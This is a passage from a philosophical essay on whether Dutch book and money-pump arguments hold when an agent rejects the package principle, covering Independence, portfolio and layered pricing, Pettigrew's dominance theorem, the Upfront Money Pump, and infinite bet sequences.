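Samuelson argued against such preferences in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952). If a coin lands heads, it has not landed tails, so he saw no reason why your choice about what to receive on heads should be "contaminated" by what you would have received on tails. This argument doesn't extend to two bets that you hold at once, since you may have to pay for both.

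Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015) that preferences can reasonably depend on what might have happened. One of their examples, from the economist Peter Diamond, concerns a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either patient. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", no utility function allows this preference, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and can't be higher than both. The coin toss seems better because the patient who loses at least had a chance.

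A defender of Independence can reply that the outcomes are described too coarsely. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" could have a higher utility than "Ann gets the kidney because the hospital picked her", and then the coin toss can have the highest expected utility. The disappointment of watching the film could be included in the outcome in the same way. This reply is fair where the agent cares about the difference, since a final outcome is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. But if we split outcomes whenever a preference seemed to violate Independence, the axiom would no longer rule anything out.

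Bradley and Stefánsson also find a gap in Samuelson's argument. He argued that because only what actually happens matters, the value of what you would get on heads is independent of what you would get on tails. They show that you can accept either claim without the other.

### Which kind is at issue in an escape

When someone claims to escape a sure-loss argument by refusing the package, we should ask why they refuse it. They may say that losing every bet would leave them unable to pay for the bus, or that they have already bet enough money on the same coin. In either case, the value they place on each bet depends on what else they hold. This is a good answer to a Dutch book in dollars, but it doesn't show that they can safely break the rules of expected utility theory, because an expected-utility maximiser could refuse for the same reason. Similarly, an AI system that refused a bundle of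 trades because the combined losses would exhaust its budget would not be a counterexample to the claim that advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximisers.

The traveller and the agent with $100 had ordinary credences that obeyed the addition rule, so these cases don't show that it is reasonable for credences to break it. They help the agent that refused the book on the two horses answer one argument against its credences, but they don't support those credences. A defender of that argument can also try to remove the effect of holdings by restating the bets in units of utility.

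If the person instead refuses because of what might have happened, they are rejecting Independence. No utility function over the same outcomes fits all their preferences, so they are a real exception to expected utility theory, though this doesn't settle whether they can avoid a sure loss.

The two can be hard to tell apart from a single choice. In another of Diecidue and Wakker's examples, someone prefers $9 to a ticket that pays $20 on heads, and also to one that pays $20 on tails. A very poor person with logarithmic utility might have these preferences. But someone with $100,000 and the same kind of utility function would value each ticket at within a tenth of a cent of $10, so their wealth could hardly explain a preference for $9. Diecidue and Wakker think a better explanation for modest stakes is that people give the $20 a weight below 0.45, despite its probability of 0.5, because it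 is the better of the two possible results. The weight then depends on what the ticket would have paid had the coin landed the other way, which expected utility theory does not allow.

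## Can the package principle be defended or weakened?

The agent with $100 refused a pair of coin bets because each extra dollar matters less to it than the last. A defender of Dutch book arguments can remove this reason for refusing by setting the stakes in utility instead of dollars.

### Paying in utility

A bet paid in utility raises or lowers the agent's utility by a fixed amount, regardless of how its other bets turn out. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the bet has to change the agent's wealth by a fixed percentage. The original coin bet took the agent from $100 to $170 or $60, so the new version increases its wealth by 70% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. Two of these bets on the same toss leave it with $289 or $36. The certainty equivalent is √(289 × 36) = $102, so the agent now accepts the pair as well as each bet alone. The certainty equivalent is also $102 if the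 bets are on separate tosses.

The package principle holds for any expected-utility maximiser. The utilities of two bets add up in each possible case, and the agent uses the same probabilities for both, so the value of the pair is the sum of the separate values.

One practical problem is that utility isn't an objective commodity, as Susan Vineberg notes in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A bettor would have to know the agent's utility function and all its other bets to work out how many dollars to pay.

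A more serious problem is that the defence relies on expected utility theory, which sure-loss arguments were supposed to support. Armendt notes that someone who doubts additivity can find an axiom to doubt in each of the leading theories. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey said of one such axiom, his own, "The axiom is there because we need it". Vineberg cites Mark Kaplan's related complaint that the theory of preference and utility the argument depends on doesn't emerge from the argument's usual presentation.

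Anyone who accepts the axioms hardly needs the Dutch book, since the representation theorems for agents without given probabilities already yield credences that obey the rules of probability. Armendt still sees a use for the Dutch book. The theorem produces a function that behaves like a probability but doesn't explain why we should call this function the agent's beliefs, and thinking about bets helps explain that.

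Using utility instead of dollars also leaves the agent's credences unchanged. The proof of additivity used one set of probabilities for every bet, and the agent betting on the two horses doesn't have such a set. It can value tickets that yield 100 units of utility at 40 each and the pair at 60, just as it did with dollars. We have ruled out risk aversion as an explanation, but line 4 of the argument still has no support. Vineberg adds, citing Patrick Maher, that an agent would not necessarily be irrational even if its credences and utilities did commit it to accepting a sure loss.

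### Keeping the stakes small

Diecidue and Wakker consider additivity reasonable for moderate stakes, because receiving one modest bet hardly changes what the agent needs, so it shouldn't change how the agent compares two others. De Finetti also limited the stakes. But stakes can be too small, since people have what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles".

Schick answers that an agent that foresees the Dutch book can still value the set of bets at less than the sum of their individual values, however small the stakes.

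Armendt asks what reason an agent could have for valuing two tickets together at less than the sum of their separate prices. The natural reason is that losses get worse as they accumulate, so losing on both tickets is more than twice as bad as losing on one. But then the agent should also object to doubling the stake on a single ticket, which doubles the loss too. An agent that prices tickets by its credences at every stake doesn't object to this. It would pay $80 for two tickets on h, and lose all $80 if h were false, so fear of accumulated losses can't explain why it will pay only $60 for one ticket on each horse. In Armendt's view, someone who gives this reason is rejecting the usual idea of credence, on which your confidence in a claim doesn't vary with the stakes, and isn't finding a fallacy in the Dutch book argument.

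This reply covers only packages worth less than their parts. Armendt acknowledges that it doesn't apply to a buyer who would pay extra for a policy against both fire and flood, though he thinks such cases are harder to find. He also allows that an agent might reject additivity for no particular reason, which he calls "a weak sort of objection". The horse agent has a reason of sorts, since its credence in "h or k" is only 0.6, but the argument was meant to settle whether that credence is acceptable.

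### Two prices for one option

Armendt's other defence is that an agent with one price for the two tickets and another for the ticket on "h or k" shows divided-mind inconsistency, because it gives one thing two values. On this view, which follows Ramsey and Skyrms, the sure loss only illustrates a flaw the agent has even if it never meets a bettor. The charge also applies to some Dutch books that need only one bet. An agent that values a $1 ticket on a tautology at 90 cents values it differently from a gift of $1, although both are certain to give it $1.

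Vineberg replies that people can break the rules of probability without holding two opinions about the same proposition. For example, someone who doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it, and someone else could have the same confidence in every proposition. As for the addition rule, she argues that treating a pair of bets, one on h and one on k, as the same option as a single bet on "h or k" already presumes that values are additive.

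Her last objection needs some care, because an agent can recognise that the pair and the single ticket pay the same without adding any values. We assume additivity only when we treat the $80 total of the separate prices as the agent's price for the pair, and Armendt concedes that no principle of consistency requires the agent to accept that.

### Agents that want only money

The philosopher David Christensen tried to separate the sure-loss argument from what people want. He argued that credences sanction certain bets as fair whether or not anyone would take them, and that incoherent credences sanction a set of bets that can't be fair. This still required a step from sanctioning each bet to sanctioning all of them together. In 2004 Christensen therefore limited the claim to "simple agents", who value only money and value it linearly. If incoherent credences are defective in a simple agent,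 he argued, the fault lies in the credences, so they are defective in everyone.

Vineberg objects that credences sanction bets only in combination with preferences. Christensen could therefore show at most that incoherent credences are faulty when combined with a simple agent's preferences, and they might be harmless with other preferences. Vineberg even doubts that they are always faulty in simple agents, because a simple agent would make money from its incoherence if the bettors around it always took the losing side of the book.

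Another difficulty is that a simple agent with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 can see from the bottom row of the book that it would end up $20 poorer, and refuse because it only wants money. Valuing money linearly determines how much the agent wants $20, but not how it should price a bundle when its credences are incoherent. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* makes the similar point that if an incoherent agent cares about the net outcome of all its transactions, and not just the current one, it isn't clear why it should make all three trades.

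### Pricing the whole portfolio

An agent that wants to refuse the book needs a way to value a bundle of trades. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2014) describes a natural method, in which the agent multiplies each total that its portfolio might pay by its credence that it will receive that total, then adds the results. The three trades together pay −$20 whatever happens, and the agent is certain of that total, so it values the book at −$20 and refuses it.

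Brian Hedden had already argued, in *Incoherence without Exploitability* (2013), that agents should evaluate even a single bet in this way, and not by the usual rule of multiplying the stake by the credence. Pettigrew calls Hedden's criticism the expected utility objection, and it applies to lines 1 to 3 of the argument, before any package comes up. Take Cináed, who is 60% confident of rain and 20% confident of no rain. By the usual rule, he should gladly sell a $100 ticket on rain for $65. By Hedden's, he should weigh a loss of $35 if it rains against a gain of $65 if it doesn't:

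0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8.

So he refuses, and the bettor cannot build the book by offering him trades like this one. The usual rule gives a different answer because it assumes that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

The objection doesn't help the horse agent if its credences do have this feature. Suppose its credence in "not h" is 0.6. Buying the ticket on h for $40 is then worth 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 40 = 0, so the trade is exactly fair, as are the other two. If each price were a dollar better for the agent, it would accept each trade separately, so it avoids the sure loss only by evaluating the trades together.

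The agent's credence in k is a poor guide to how it will bet on k. Its credence of 0.4 determines what it will pay for a ticket on k when it holds nothing else. Once it has the ticket on h, it will pay only $20 for the ticket on k, and other holdings could change the price again.

Inconsistent credences sometimes lead to the same decisions as consistent ones. Pruss considers someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. In the standard Dutch book, they pay $5.50 for each of two tickets, one that pays $10 if the claim is true and one that pays $10 if it is false, and are certain to lose $1. Pruss's method values each purchase as a whole gamble, at 0.6 × 4.50 − 0.6 × 5.50 = −$0.60, so they refuse both. They will pay up to $5 for either ticket, as would someone with credences of 0.5. Pruss suggests more generally that whenever inconsistent credences are immune to Dutch books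 under his method, some consistent credences would lead to all the same decisions. An observer who saw only the bets would then have no reason to attribute inconsistent credences to the agent.

The method can also give conflicting advice, depending on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cináed has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. But when he also considers wind, he gives 0.2 to each of the two rainy possibilities and 0.3 to each of the two dry ones. He must buy one of two $4 tickets, one that pays $10 if it rains and one that pays $10 if it doesn't. If he calculates with two possibilities, the rain ticket is worth $2 more than its price and the other is worth exactly its price. If he calculates with four, these values are swapped. Hedden blames Cináed's credences for the conflict. Pettigrew thinks it is natural to conclude that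 agents are permitted to follow the calculation but not required to.

### A sure loss from a single swap

Portfolio pricing has a worse problem. Suppose the horse agent has a contract that pays $100 whatever happens. Someone offers to exchange it for a contract that pays $97 if Stewball wins, $98 if Molly wins and $99 if neither does. The agent's credence in "neither" is 0.4, because its credence in "h or k" is 0.6. It values the new contract at

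0.4 × 97 + 0.4 × 98 + 0.4 × 99 = $117.60,

and the old one at $100. So it makes the swap and loses at least a dollar whatever happens.

The agent's credences in the three separate results add up to 1.2, but its credence that one of the three will occur is 1. It uses the latter to value the contract when the payment is the same in every case. If the payments differ by even a dollar, it has to use the separate credences, and the value it assigns to the contract jumps.

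Pruss (2019) calls this kind of loss an incremental Dutch book, because the agent accepts the loss of $1 to $3 only when it already holds something. Pruss conjectured that every agent with non-additive credences that prices its portfolio this way is open to such a book.

Pettigrew proved a theorem that shows how general the problem is. One option dominates another if it is better in every possible case. An agent using Hedden's rule always values the dominating option more highly if and only if its credences obey the probability rules up to a constant multiple. Credences that break the addition rule therefore fail this test, though credences that are all exactly half a coherent agent's can pass, because halving every value doesn't change the order of the options. Hedden had given an example of incoherent credences that no set of bets could exploit under his rule, and Pettigrew found a dominated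 option that an agent with those credences would choose. He says that being safe from Dutch books does not help such an agent if what is wrong with a Dutch book is that refusing it would be better in every case.

Pettigrew rules out the constant multiple by using the usual rule in one narrow case, where the agent gives the lowest possible credence to the negation of what it is betting on. Hedden's rule gives very bad results there. In Pettigrew's example, Dima has a credence of 0 that it won't rain and only 0.01 that it will. Under Hedden's rule, the dry case has a weight of 0, so she should pay $99 for a $100 ticket on rain. If the usual rule applies in such cases, an agent with a credence of 0.9 in a tautology and 0 in its negation will sell a $100 ticket on the tautology for $90.

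Pettigrew's argument compares two options, each priced as a whole, rather than combining separately acceptable bets, so an agent can't answer it by rejecting the package principle. But the argument relies on a particular way of pricing options, and there is a better one.

### Pricing in layers

In *Expected utility and inconsistent credences*, Pruss (2019) proposes adding up a gamble's value in layers. The contract pays $97, $98 or $99, so the first layer is a certain $97. The agent gets at least one more dollar if Stewball doesn't win. Its credence that he won't is 0.6, so the second layer adds 60 cents. The third layer is another dollar if neither horse wins, which adds 40 cents. The contract is worth $98 in total, so the agent keeps its $100.

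Layers give the same answer as the ordinary calculation when an agent's credences are coherent. They also remove the jump for an incoherent agent, since changing every payment by at most a dollar changes the total by at most a dollar. Pruss shows that an agent using this method can't be Dutch-booked as long as its credences are monotone, meaning that it is never more confident of a claim than of anything the claim entails. The horse agent's credences are monotone, though they break the addition rule. Pruss recommends the method as "harm reduction" for agents with inconsistent credences, and later developed it in *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences* (2021).

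The protection depends on the agent pricing each new bet together with everything it already holds. If it prices the three horse trades in layers but one at a time, each is worth exactly $0, as before. If each price then improves by a dollar in the agent's favor, the agent takes all three trades and loses $17.

### Bets that do not hedge one another

Layer pricing also arises when we weaken the package principle instead of abandoning it. Diecidue and Wakker observe that in their examples of reasonable-looking books, the good results of one bet make up for the bad results of another. They therefore require the principle only for comonotonic bets, which don't hedge one another in this way. Two bets are comonotonic if moving from one case to another never raises one bet's payoff while lowering the other's. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) describes this condition as the one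 that minimises the possibilities for hedging.

Diecidue and Wakker assume, as de Finetti did, that payoffs are in units of utility. Under the full package principle, only an agent that maximises expected value avoids books. With the same assumptions about its preferences, an agent avoids books under the weaker principle if and only if it maximises Choquet expected value.

This method values a contract in layers, using a weight for each event instead of a credence. An impossible event has a weight of 0, a certain event has a weight of 1, and an event's weight is never less than that of any event it includes. When there are two possible payoffs, the better one gets the weight of the event that produces it, and the worse one gets 1 minus that weight. Suppose heads and tails each have a weight of 0.4, and consider three contracts on one coin toss.

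| Contract | Heads | Tails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 8 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 8 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 |
| A and B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A and C | 70 | 10 | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 10 = 34 |

A and B hedge each other, so together they are worth 4 more than the sum of their separate values. A and C both do better on heads, and together they are worth exactly the sum of their separate values.

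The weaker principle no longer supports line 4 of the argument against the horse agent, because a ticket on Stewball and a ticket on Molly are not comonotonic. Each pays when the other doesn't. The theorem allows weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and Cináed's 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain. It also allows the preferences of the roulette player, who likes every single-number bet if each number has a weight above 1/36.

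The restricted principle still applies to Aarav, who has a credence of 0.7 that the Eiffel Tower is over 200 metres tall and 0.5 that it is over 100. He prefers a $100 ticket on the first claim to $69, and $51 to a $100 ticket on the second. These tickets don't hedge each other, since there is no height at which the first pays and the second doesn't. If he acts on both preferences, he pays $69 for the first ticket and gives up the second for $51, which leaves him at least $18 worse off whatever the tower's height. So the restricted principle still supports the rule that you should never be more confident of a claim than of what it entails, but it no longer supports the addition rule.

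Diecidue and Wakker consider their theorem about the restricted package principle useful mainly for describing how people behave, and don't recommend it as a standard of rationality. The payoffs are already in units of utility, so the agent can't claim that its second gain matters less than its first. The agent's weights depend on what would have happened otherwise, which violates Independence. In 1989, the economist David Schmeidler used the same restriction to weaken Independence, and his theory can describe ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known chances.

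### Other ways to combine bets

Miranda and Zaffalon (2022) take a more general approach, based on desirable gambles, in *Nonlinear desirability theory*. They drop the axiom that the sum of two desirable gambles is desirable, and instead allow almost any consistent rule for inferring which other gambles an agent should find desirable from those it already does. An agent avoids a sure loss if the rule never leads from its desirable gambles to one that loses in every case.

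Whether the horse agent avoids a sure loss then depends on the rule. Suppose it finds each of the three trades desirable at the improved prices. If sums of desirable gambles are desirable, the agent is committed to losing $17. If the only rule is that anything at least as good as a desirable gamble is desirable, the agent avoids a sure loss, because each trade wins in at least one case and so does anything at least as good. The theory allows either rule, so anyone who wants to show that the agent is committed to a sure loss still has to argue for adding the bets up.

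Miranda and Zaffalon also show that if the sum of any two desirable gambles is desirable, there is at least one ordinary probability function on which none of the agent's desirable gambles has a negative expected value. If another rule replaces addition, there may be no such function. They don't regard this as a defect, because sets of probabilities are no longer central to the theory. But Dutch book arguments were supposed to show that rational credences are probabilities, and here that conclusion depends on the package principle.

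Wheeler's proposal, which adds utilities instead of money, is a more modest change. For the agent with $100, combining two coin bets on the same toss in this way gives a gamble that wins $189 or loses $64, which are the changes in wealth from the percentage bets. The agent finds this combination desirable. Buying both dollar bets would instead give it a gamble that wins $140 or loses $80, which Wheeler's axiom doesn't require it to want. The axiom avoids the counterexamples to the package principle because the combination it covers is no longer the bundle that a bettor would sell. Wheeler also proves that an agent satisfying his axioms and some technical conditions accepts a gamble when a weighted sum of the gamble's utilities is at least zero. The weights reflect the agent's beliefs and still add up in the ordinary way, so the proposal doesn't excuse the horse agent, although it does excuse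 the agent with $100.

If bets need not combine by simple addition, the order in which an agent buys them can matter. Miranda and Zaffalon note that bet A may be desirable after the agent has bought bet B, even though B would not be desirable after A. The agent would hold the same two bets in either order, but whether it buys both could depend on which one the bettor offers first.

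## Does refusing the bundle help when offers come one at a time?

An agent can refuse a Dutch book because the bettor offers all the bets together. The dean offered his swaps one at a time, so it isn't obvious that rejecting the package principle gives the candidate a reason to refuse any of them.

Schick thought it did. In the 1986 paper that attacked value additivity, he argued that a money pump assumes additivity over time, meaning that each swap must be worth as much to the agent after the earlier swaps as it would be alone. The candidate might gladly pay $20 for any one of the swaps. But when the third comes up, they can look back, see that it would return them to where they started, and decline. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz quotes Schick's comment that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders".

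The candidate could stop judging each offer in isolation by looking ahead to where the offers lead, or by looking back at what they have already given up. Looking ahead is the easier defence to justify, since nobody thinks a rational agent should ignore the future.

### Looking ahead

In the original story the candidate chose myopically, judging each offer as if it were their only choice. Suppose the dean announces all three offers in advance. The first two swaps are free, and the last, from B back to A, costs $20. The candidate still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would prefer A to B even if A cost $20.

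Knowing the offers isn't enough. The candidate might plan to make two swaps and stop at B. But once they hold B, they will prefer paying $20 for A to keeping B, and they can no longer have A for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this naive choice, because the agent picks a plan for its result without considering whether it will stick to the plan.

Backward induction avoids this mistake by starting with the last choice. At the third offer, the candidate would hold B and would pay $20 to swap it for A. At the second offer, they would hold C. If they accepted, they would go on to take the third offer and end up with A minus $20. They would rather keep C, so they would decline. At the first offer, then, accepting leads to C and declining leaves them with A. They accept, end up with C, and pay nothing.

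Schick was therefore right about the standard pump. Rabinowicz shows that longer pumps of the same kind fail too. An agent that correctly predicts its own choices knows where accepting the first offer will lead, so it accepts only if it prefers that outcome to what it already has.

### An exploiter who keeps asking

Foresight works against the standard pump because declining an offer ends the series. In 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump in which declining doesn't end the series. The dean still makes three offers, but whenever the candidate declines one, the dean repeats it in the next round.

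In the last round, the candidate will accept whatever swap is available, because they prefer the new contract and no more offers follow. They will also accept in the earlier rounds, because declining only leaves them with one fewer swap by the end. If they accept all three offers, they finish with A minus $20. If they decline the first and accept the next two, they finish with B. They prefer A minus $20 to B, so they accept the first offer and end up paying $20 for the contract they started with.

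Critics doubted that the candidate could rely on these predictions. Backward induction assumes that an agent would choose rationally at every later point, even those it could reach only by choosing irrationally. But an agent that has just chosen irrationally may have reason to expect that it will do so again.

Gustafsson shows how this doubt could save the candidate from paying. Suppose they expect to choose badly after accepting the first swap and end up with C, but to choose well after declining it and end up with B. They prefer B to C, so they should decline. Accepting would then be irrational, so the bad choices they predict would come only after an irrational choice, when we can't insist that they would choose well. The candidate can therefore hold these expectations consistently.

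Rabinowicz thought that in a short pump, an agent confident of its own rationality could dismiss a slip as an isolated mistake. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty replies that some agents would lose confidence after a single slip, and that two in a row would look more like a tendency.

### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers and ending the series once the candidate accepts one. They call this the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate starts with A and knows all of the following in advance.

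| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A | They have A and are $20 poorer | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for B | They have B | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3. Swap A for C | They have C | They keep A for free |

We again start from the end. At offer 3 the choice is between C and A. The candidate prefers C, so they would accept.

Accepting offer 2 gives them B, while declining leads to offer 3, where they would take C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept.

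Accepting offer 1 means paying $20 to keep A. Declining it leads to offer 2, where they would take B, so the choice is between A minus $20 and B. They prefer A minus $20, so they pay. If they had refused all three offers, they would have ended up with the same contract and all their money.

The candidate pays to avoid reaching the second offer, where they know they would give up A for B. A myopic candidate would do better. They would refuse to pay for a contract they already had, refuse to swap A for B, and then swap A for C at no charge. Foresight protected the candidate from the standard pump, but here it leads them to pay, so Schick's advice to look ahead is no defence.

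### Why less trust is needed

Accepting any offer ends the series, so the candidate can reach a later offer only by declining the earlier ones. This lets Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue for the payment without saying how anyone would choose after a mistake. They assume only that an agent that has made no irrational choices so far will keep choosing rationally, and will trust itself to do so as long as it makes none.

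Suppose it is rational to decline offer 1. The candidate would then reach offer 2 still rational and still trusting themselves. If they declined offer 2 as well, they would expect to take C at offer 3, so they would be giving up B for C, which is irrational by their own preferences. They would therefore take B at offer 2. But then declining offer 1 means giving up A minus $20 for B, which is also irrational. So the candidate must accept offer 1.

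This proof doesn't work for the pump with repeated offers. It would again begin by supposing that declining the first offer is rational, which leaves open that accepting it is a mistake. But in that pump, the candidate has more choices to make after accepting. If accepting might be a mistake, we can't say how the candidate would make those choices, so we can't show that accepting is better.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule, self-regulation, that would still let the candidate escape the loss. The rule requires an agent to avoid, if it can, any option that may lead to a result it wouldn't choose if all the possible results were offered together. If offered A, B, C and A minus $20 together, the candidate might pick any of the first three but not the last, because A for free is better. The rule therefore requires them to decline offer 1. Gustafsson replies that the proof above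 also applies to agents who follow this rule.

He also builds a pump that the rule doesn't block. The candidate now starts with a lottery that gives an equal chance of each of the three contracts. They can pay a small sum to keep the lottery. If they refuse, the dean will offer to swap whichever contract they win for the one they prefer to it, at twice that sum, and they will accept. Refusing therefore leads to the same chances of each contract at double the cost. Both results are worse than keeping the lottery for free, so the rule doesn't pick out either option, and the candidate pays the smaller sum at the start.

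An agent can also lose more than $20. In the ruinous version of the Upfront Money Pump, the last offer is C for one cent. The offer before that is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first offer, which is A for $1,000,000.02. At each offer, the agent compares one option with the next option in its cycle at a cent less. If a one-cent difference never changes its preference, however much it is already paying, it will accept the first offer and pay over a million dollars for what it already had. Many agents' preferences would change once the sums became large, so they wouldn't meet this condition. But the basic argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Gustafsson cites Schick himself for the point that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough.

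### There is no bundle to refuse

Denying the package principle doesn't block the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate compares C with A, then B with C, then A minus $20 with B. Each comparison is between two complete final results, so the candidate never has to add the value of one swap to the value of another. The candidate makes only one trade, paying $20 to keep A.

Non-additive values make no difference either. Suppose the candidate owns a house that would be worth more to them if they had contract B. The prospect of having B already includes the house, because a prospect covers everything the agent cares about. The dollar prices of the agent with $100 from the coin bets aren't additive, but the pump doesn't work on that agent because its ranking of wealth levels has no cycle.

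For the same reason, the pump doesn't save the Dutch book argument. The agent that broke the addition rule when betting on the two horses can value each whole portfolio in layers, as Pruss recommends. This gives every portfolio a single number, so the agent's preferences among portfolios can't form a cycle. They still violate Independence, but Gustafsson has separate pumps for agents that do that.

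One of Dougherty's money pumps does depend on how an agent values packages. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with a pint of each. A vendor announces three trades: her vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry, then a pint of strawberry for one of chocolate, then a pint of chocolate for one of vanilla. If she accepts all three, she again has one pint of each, but less money.

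Jones doesn't need backward induction to see that she should accept, since each trade improves her position whatever she does about the other two. But this is true only if her preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she has. Dougherty admits that his argument doesn't apply to Smith, whose preferences form the same cycle over single pints but not over two or more. The Upfront Money Pump would still work on Smith if the seller dealt in single pints. Dougherty's argument also fails if accepting one trade would cause Jones to accept the others, because she would then have to consider the three trades together.

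### What the pump assumes instead

Decision-tree separability replaces the package principle. It is the assumption that which choices are rational at a point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. When the candidate considered offer 3, they asked only whether they preferred C or A, regardless of the fact that they would already have declined two offers, or why.

Schick's other suggestion, that the agent should look back, conflicts with this assumption. Someone might prefer A minus $20 to B in general, but prefer B to "A minus $20 when I could have kept A for free". They would then decline offer 1. Gustafsson replies that, without some limit, such fine descriptions could be used to excuse any sequence of choices. He would count two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care about a missed opportunity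 for its own sake. An agent that takes its past choices into account has to reject that claim, along with the form of separability that the pump uses.

Some philosophers, including Teddy Seidenfeld and Lara Buchak, have raised a different difficulty. At offer 1, the candidate can't make their later self turn down B and C, so they can't be sure of keeping A for free, and paying $20 may be the best they can do. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is reasonable given the candidate's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their circular structure prevents the candidate from being sure of keeping A for free.

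Besides separability, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent uses backward induction, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
2. Whenever it prefers one thing to another, there is some payment, however small, that would leave the preference unchanged.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept by walking away from every offer.
4. Someone could actually make this series of offers.
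5. If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The second premise rules out an agent that avoids exploitation by never paying for anything. Gustafsson defends it for someone who cares only about whole dollars and won't give up even one, by saying that the exploiter can charge that person a small chance of losing a dollar.

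The fourth premise can fail if an outcome depends on what else was available. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if the only alternative to staying at home is mountaineering, they prefer mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Nobody can offer them a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative was Rome", so a preference between those two can't be part of a pump. Gustafsson answers by describing the second option as staying at home without being a coward, which someone could offer alongside mountaineering.

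### From a loss to a flaw

The fifth premise moves the argument from the payment to the preferences. The post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), on the M-Phi blog, compares this kind of argument, which condemns a state of mind for the choices it leads to, with the biblical advice to know false prophets by their fruits.

Rabinowicz isn't convinced, even though he invented one of the pumps. He thinks we should judge a preference by its grounds as well as its consequences, and people can have understandable grounds for cyclic preferences. For example, someone might compare three options in three respects, and prefer one option to another whenever it is better in at least two. If each option is best in one respect, second in another and last in the third, these comparisons can form a cycle.

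He supports his doubt with a case about credences. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a brainwasher will lower their credence in some claim to 0.5 by tomorrow. They also think that if this happens, the claim will still be 75% likely to be true. A bookmaker sells them two bets today. One costs $1 and pays $5 if the brainwashing happens. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if there is no brainwashing. Both prices are fair given the person's present credences.

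If the brainwashing happens, the bookmaker will offer tomorrow to buy back the second bet for $10, which the person will then consider fair. Without the brainwashing, the person loses $1 on the first bet. With it, they gain $4 on the first bet and lose $5 on the second, so they lose $1 either way.

Refusing today's bets doesn't help if the bookmaker is persistent and will offer to buy such a bet for $10 tomorrow whatever happens today, because the person can foresee that they would sell. If the bookmaker also adds a small reward to each bet, then by backward induction they should take all three, even though they foresee the loss. Yet their present credences seem reasonable, since anyone who expects to be brainwashed should distrust their future opinions. Rabinowicz concludes that being exploitable doesn't prove that someone is irrational.

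Rabinowicz acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because an agent with cyclic preferences keeps the same preferences throughout and so doesn't expect its judgement to get worse. He adds a second comparison, with a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. Of three things they might own, the wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader can have the wife swap x for y, the husband swap y for z, and the wife swap z for x, and charge them for it. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and neither has acted irrationally. Rabinowicz thinks a single agent at different times may be like this couple. Coordination over time is desirable, but he doesn't think rationality requires it.

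Brian Hedden makes a similar argument by comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose rationally and both end up worse off than they could have been. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players have different preferences. The candidate has the same preferences at all three offers and knows all their earlier choices, so they ought to be able to coordinate with themselves. The same reply applies to the couple. This reply makes the candidate's failure harder to excuse, but it doesn't settle what is wrong with preferences that have good grounds. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deliberately leave open whether exploitability shows irrationality.

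### Infinitely many offers

With infinitely many offers, even an agent with ordinary preferences and coherent credences can find every offer attractive and lose by accepting them all. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives an example from the philosopher Vann McGee. Someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers the agent the following bets on the number of tosses.

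| Bet | One toss | Two tosses | Three tosses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$3 | $0 | $0 | $1.50 |
| 2 | −$4 | +$9 | $0 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $0 | −$10 | +$21 | $0.125 |

The list of bets continues this way forever, and the first bet also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. Every bet has a positive expected value. But whichever toss lands tails, the agent wins one bet and loses $1 more than those winnings on the next, so taking all the bets loses it $1 for certain. An agent that maximises expected money satisfies the package principle for any finite number of these bets but should still refuse the infinite set.

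The paper's main example involves no chance. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She wants above all to stay in the Garden of Eden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. She may take any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking piece 1 gives her more apple and makes no difference to whether she stays. This is true of every piece, so she takes them all and God expels her.

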